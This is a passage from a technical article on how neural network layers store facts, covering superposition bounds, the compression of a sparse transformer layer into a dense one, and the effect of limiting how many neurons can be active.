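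Using more than one layer helps a model distinguish real full names from invented combinations. The input is roughly the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname. Before the nonlinearity, a neuron's totals for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan therefore add up to the same number as its totals for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. If the neuron passes its threshold for both real players, it must also pass it for at least one of the invented names. Earlier layers can prevent this by giving each full name its own direction, much as random input weights separate keys in the constructions by Nichani and colleagues.

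The team found partial support for this idea. The outputs of most of the feedforward layers had lost 60 to 70% of the additive structure of the names, compared with 20 to 40% when the team shuffled the weights. But the sport became readable gradually over the five layers, so the model doesn't first separate all the names and then look up the sports.

One neuron did have a recognisable role, activating more strongly for a random baseball player than for a random player of another sport about 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with the average raised the loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The typical probability of the right answer therefore fell only from about 85% to 75%, so most of the information must come from elsewhere. The neuron also wasn't specific to baseball, since on Wikipedia text it responded to "External" in "External Links" and to part of the word "goalkeeping".

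Such a neuron can serve many athletes because they play the same sport. Sharing neurons this way is easy with three sports but helps much less with thousands of possible answers. The team thinks it mostly failed to reverse-engineer the lookup, so its results are better evidence against particular schemes than for any one alternative.

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) looked for memorised text in directions of weight space, each of which changes many weights together. It compares how sharply the loss curves along different directions. It concludes that memorisation is hard to pinpoint and probably widely distributed, but it traced some directions involved in reciting memorised text to particular early and late layers. Memorised text may therefore be concentrated in some layers even if it is spread over many neurons within them.

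### Computing with shared neurons

Recognising "Michael Jordan" from "Michael" and "Jordan" is an AND operation, because both parts must be present. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) asked how many neurons a network needs to compute many ANDs or similar features at once when only a few inputs are active at a time.

Adler and Shavit's lower bound uses the same counting argument as the bound for memories. If a network must be able to output its N inputs in any of the N! possible orders, depending on its weights, then those weights must hold at least log₂ N! bits, or roughly N·log₂ N. They also prove bounds of this kind for pairwise ANDs, and extend them to networks that make some mistakes.

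To compute N features with n neurons connected through n × n matrices, where each weight holds a fixed number of bits, n must grow at least as fast as √(N log N), so n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. For a million features, log₂ N! is about 18.5 million bits. At 2 bits per weight, that takes 9.2 million weights, which would fit in a single matrix with about 3,040 neurons on each side. Sharing neurons among features could therefore reduce the number of neurons from a million to a few thousand, but no further at 2 bits per weight. Adler and Shavit also construct networks that compute pairwise ANDs with on the order of √N·log N neurons, close to the bound.

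A layer can assign N features to nearly perpendicular directions with only on the order of log N neurons, far fewer than it needs to store N facts. Looking up a fact also requires weights that connect its key to its answer, so the number of directions that fit in a layer is a poor guide to the number of facts it can look up.

Even for representation alone, only a limited number of features can be active together. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) studied whether a linear map followed by ReLU can identify which of N features in d dimensions are active. If the features' directions are well spaced, it can do so for most combinations of up to about d/log N active features, ignoring constant factors. Their guarantee for every combination covers only up to about √d active features, which is 64 when d is 4,096. This matters if one vector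 has to carry many facts about a person at once.

The bounds on computation limit the total number of neurons but don't determine how many each feature should use. When each input affects only a few outputs, Adler and Shavit's construction assigns each output a small group of neurons, and these groups can overlap. Later work found the same technique in small trained networks. *Compressed Computation* (2025), by contrast, describes dense circuits in a toy model of a related problem. That model had few neurons but plenty of weights, so it did not have to use its weights efficiently.

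### Compressing a sparse layer into a dense one

In ordinary models, researchers don't know the correct list of features, so they can't check which neurons share them. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, avoided this problem by starting with a layer whose neurons were already easy to interpret. They trained a five-layer transformer on short children's stories. Each feedforward layer had 8,192 neurons, but only the eight with the highest activations could be active at a time. Most neurons had a recognisable role, such as responding to loud noises or to the moral at the end of a story.

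They then trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons, with no limit on how many could be active, to imitate one of the sparse layers. The copy's error was about 8% of the variation in the original output. For each sparse neuron, they averaged the dense neurons' activations over the inputs that activated it. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the total activation. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of each dense neuron's activity.

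One dense neuron combined four sparse neurons with unrelated roles, which dealt with body parts after "own", verbs after "they", words such as "again" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon". The dense neurons' weights reflected these mixtures. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, their average similarity to a weighted average of the corresponding sparse neurons' weights was 0.60, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs.

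If each of 8,192 features uses 20 of 1,024 neurons, the average neuron must serve 160 features, so the figure of 150 follows almost entirely from the other numbers and adds little information. The 20 is more interesting because the copy could have spread each feature over all its neurons but used about 2% of them.

But this result is based on activity, and a dense neuron may be active along with a feature without contributing much to it. Korznikov and colleagues didn't remove neurons to test this. They also note that the model is too small to represent much knowledge about the world. Its features are mostly patterns of language and storytelling, so facts such as birth cities might be spread differently.

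### Forcing only k neurons to be active

Keeping only a layer's k highest activations and setting the rest to zero might give each neuron a single meaning. For k = 1, the output always points in the direction of one neuron's output weights, so a layer with m neurons can give at most m different answers. If every fact has its own answer, the layer can store at most m facts.

Even with only k = 2 active neurons per fact, many facts can share neurons. A layer of 16,384 neurons has about 134 million pairs, four times as many as the 33.6 million facts in the earlier example. In general, there are C(m, k) ways to choose k active neurons out of m. The children's story model, with eight active out of 8,192, has about 5 × 10²⁶ possible sets. Every fact could have a different set of active neurons even if each neuron took part in thousands of facts.

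Shafiei Kafraj and Latham (2026), in *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity*, describe a memory whose capacity depends on whether several hidden neurons can be active at once. When hidden neurons compete until only one stays active, each represents a whole memory, so capacity grows only in proportion to the number of hidden neurons. When several can be active together, they represent components that many memories share, and the number of stable patterns can grow exponentially. This doesn't violate the counting bound, because the patterns are combinations of the same components. The network could not store as many arbitrary patterns.

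In practice, limiting the number of active neurons seems to make them easier to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with automatic explanations of the neurons. Predictions based on these explanations were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 66.7% for an ordinary model with the same number of neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The combinations available with k = 8 would have allowed much more mixing, but this apparently wasn't necessary for training on this data.

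The sparse model also used eight times as many feedforward weights to predict the stories as well as an ordinary model, with 8,192 neurons per layer instead of 1,024. Tightening an existing limit had a smaller effect. According to the curve that Korznikov and colleagues fitted to 35 models, lowering the limit from 64 active neurons to eight raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide offsets this. In the widest layers with eight active neurons, 23% of the neurons were almost never active, which wastes their weights.

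Cetin and colleagues' penalty seems to have had smaller drawbacks than top-k, since it left fewer than 30 neurons active while raising loss by at most 2% and adding no weights. A penalty lets the number of active neurons vary from token to token, while top-k fixes it, which may explain part of the difference. The models and training data also differed.

These experiments measured loss and test scores rather than capacity in bits. The closest measurement of stored facts comes from mixture-of-experts models, which stored only 1.3 times less per parameter than dense models, although each token used one expert in 32. However, the router in these models selects whole groups of neurons, and all the neurons in the chosen group can be active.

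Training top-k layers on synthetic biographies would directly test how facts are spread over neurons. If a layer of 16,384 neurons still stored 2 bits per parameter with eight active at a time, and each fact depended on all eight, the average neuron would help store about 16,000 facts. Such a neuron could have a single meaning only if that meaning covered all of them, as "baseball player" covers many athletes. If capacity fell by a factor of eight instead, in line with the loss on children's stories, each neuron would still help store about 2,000 facts.
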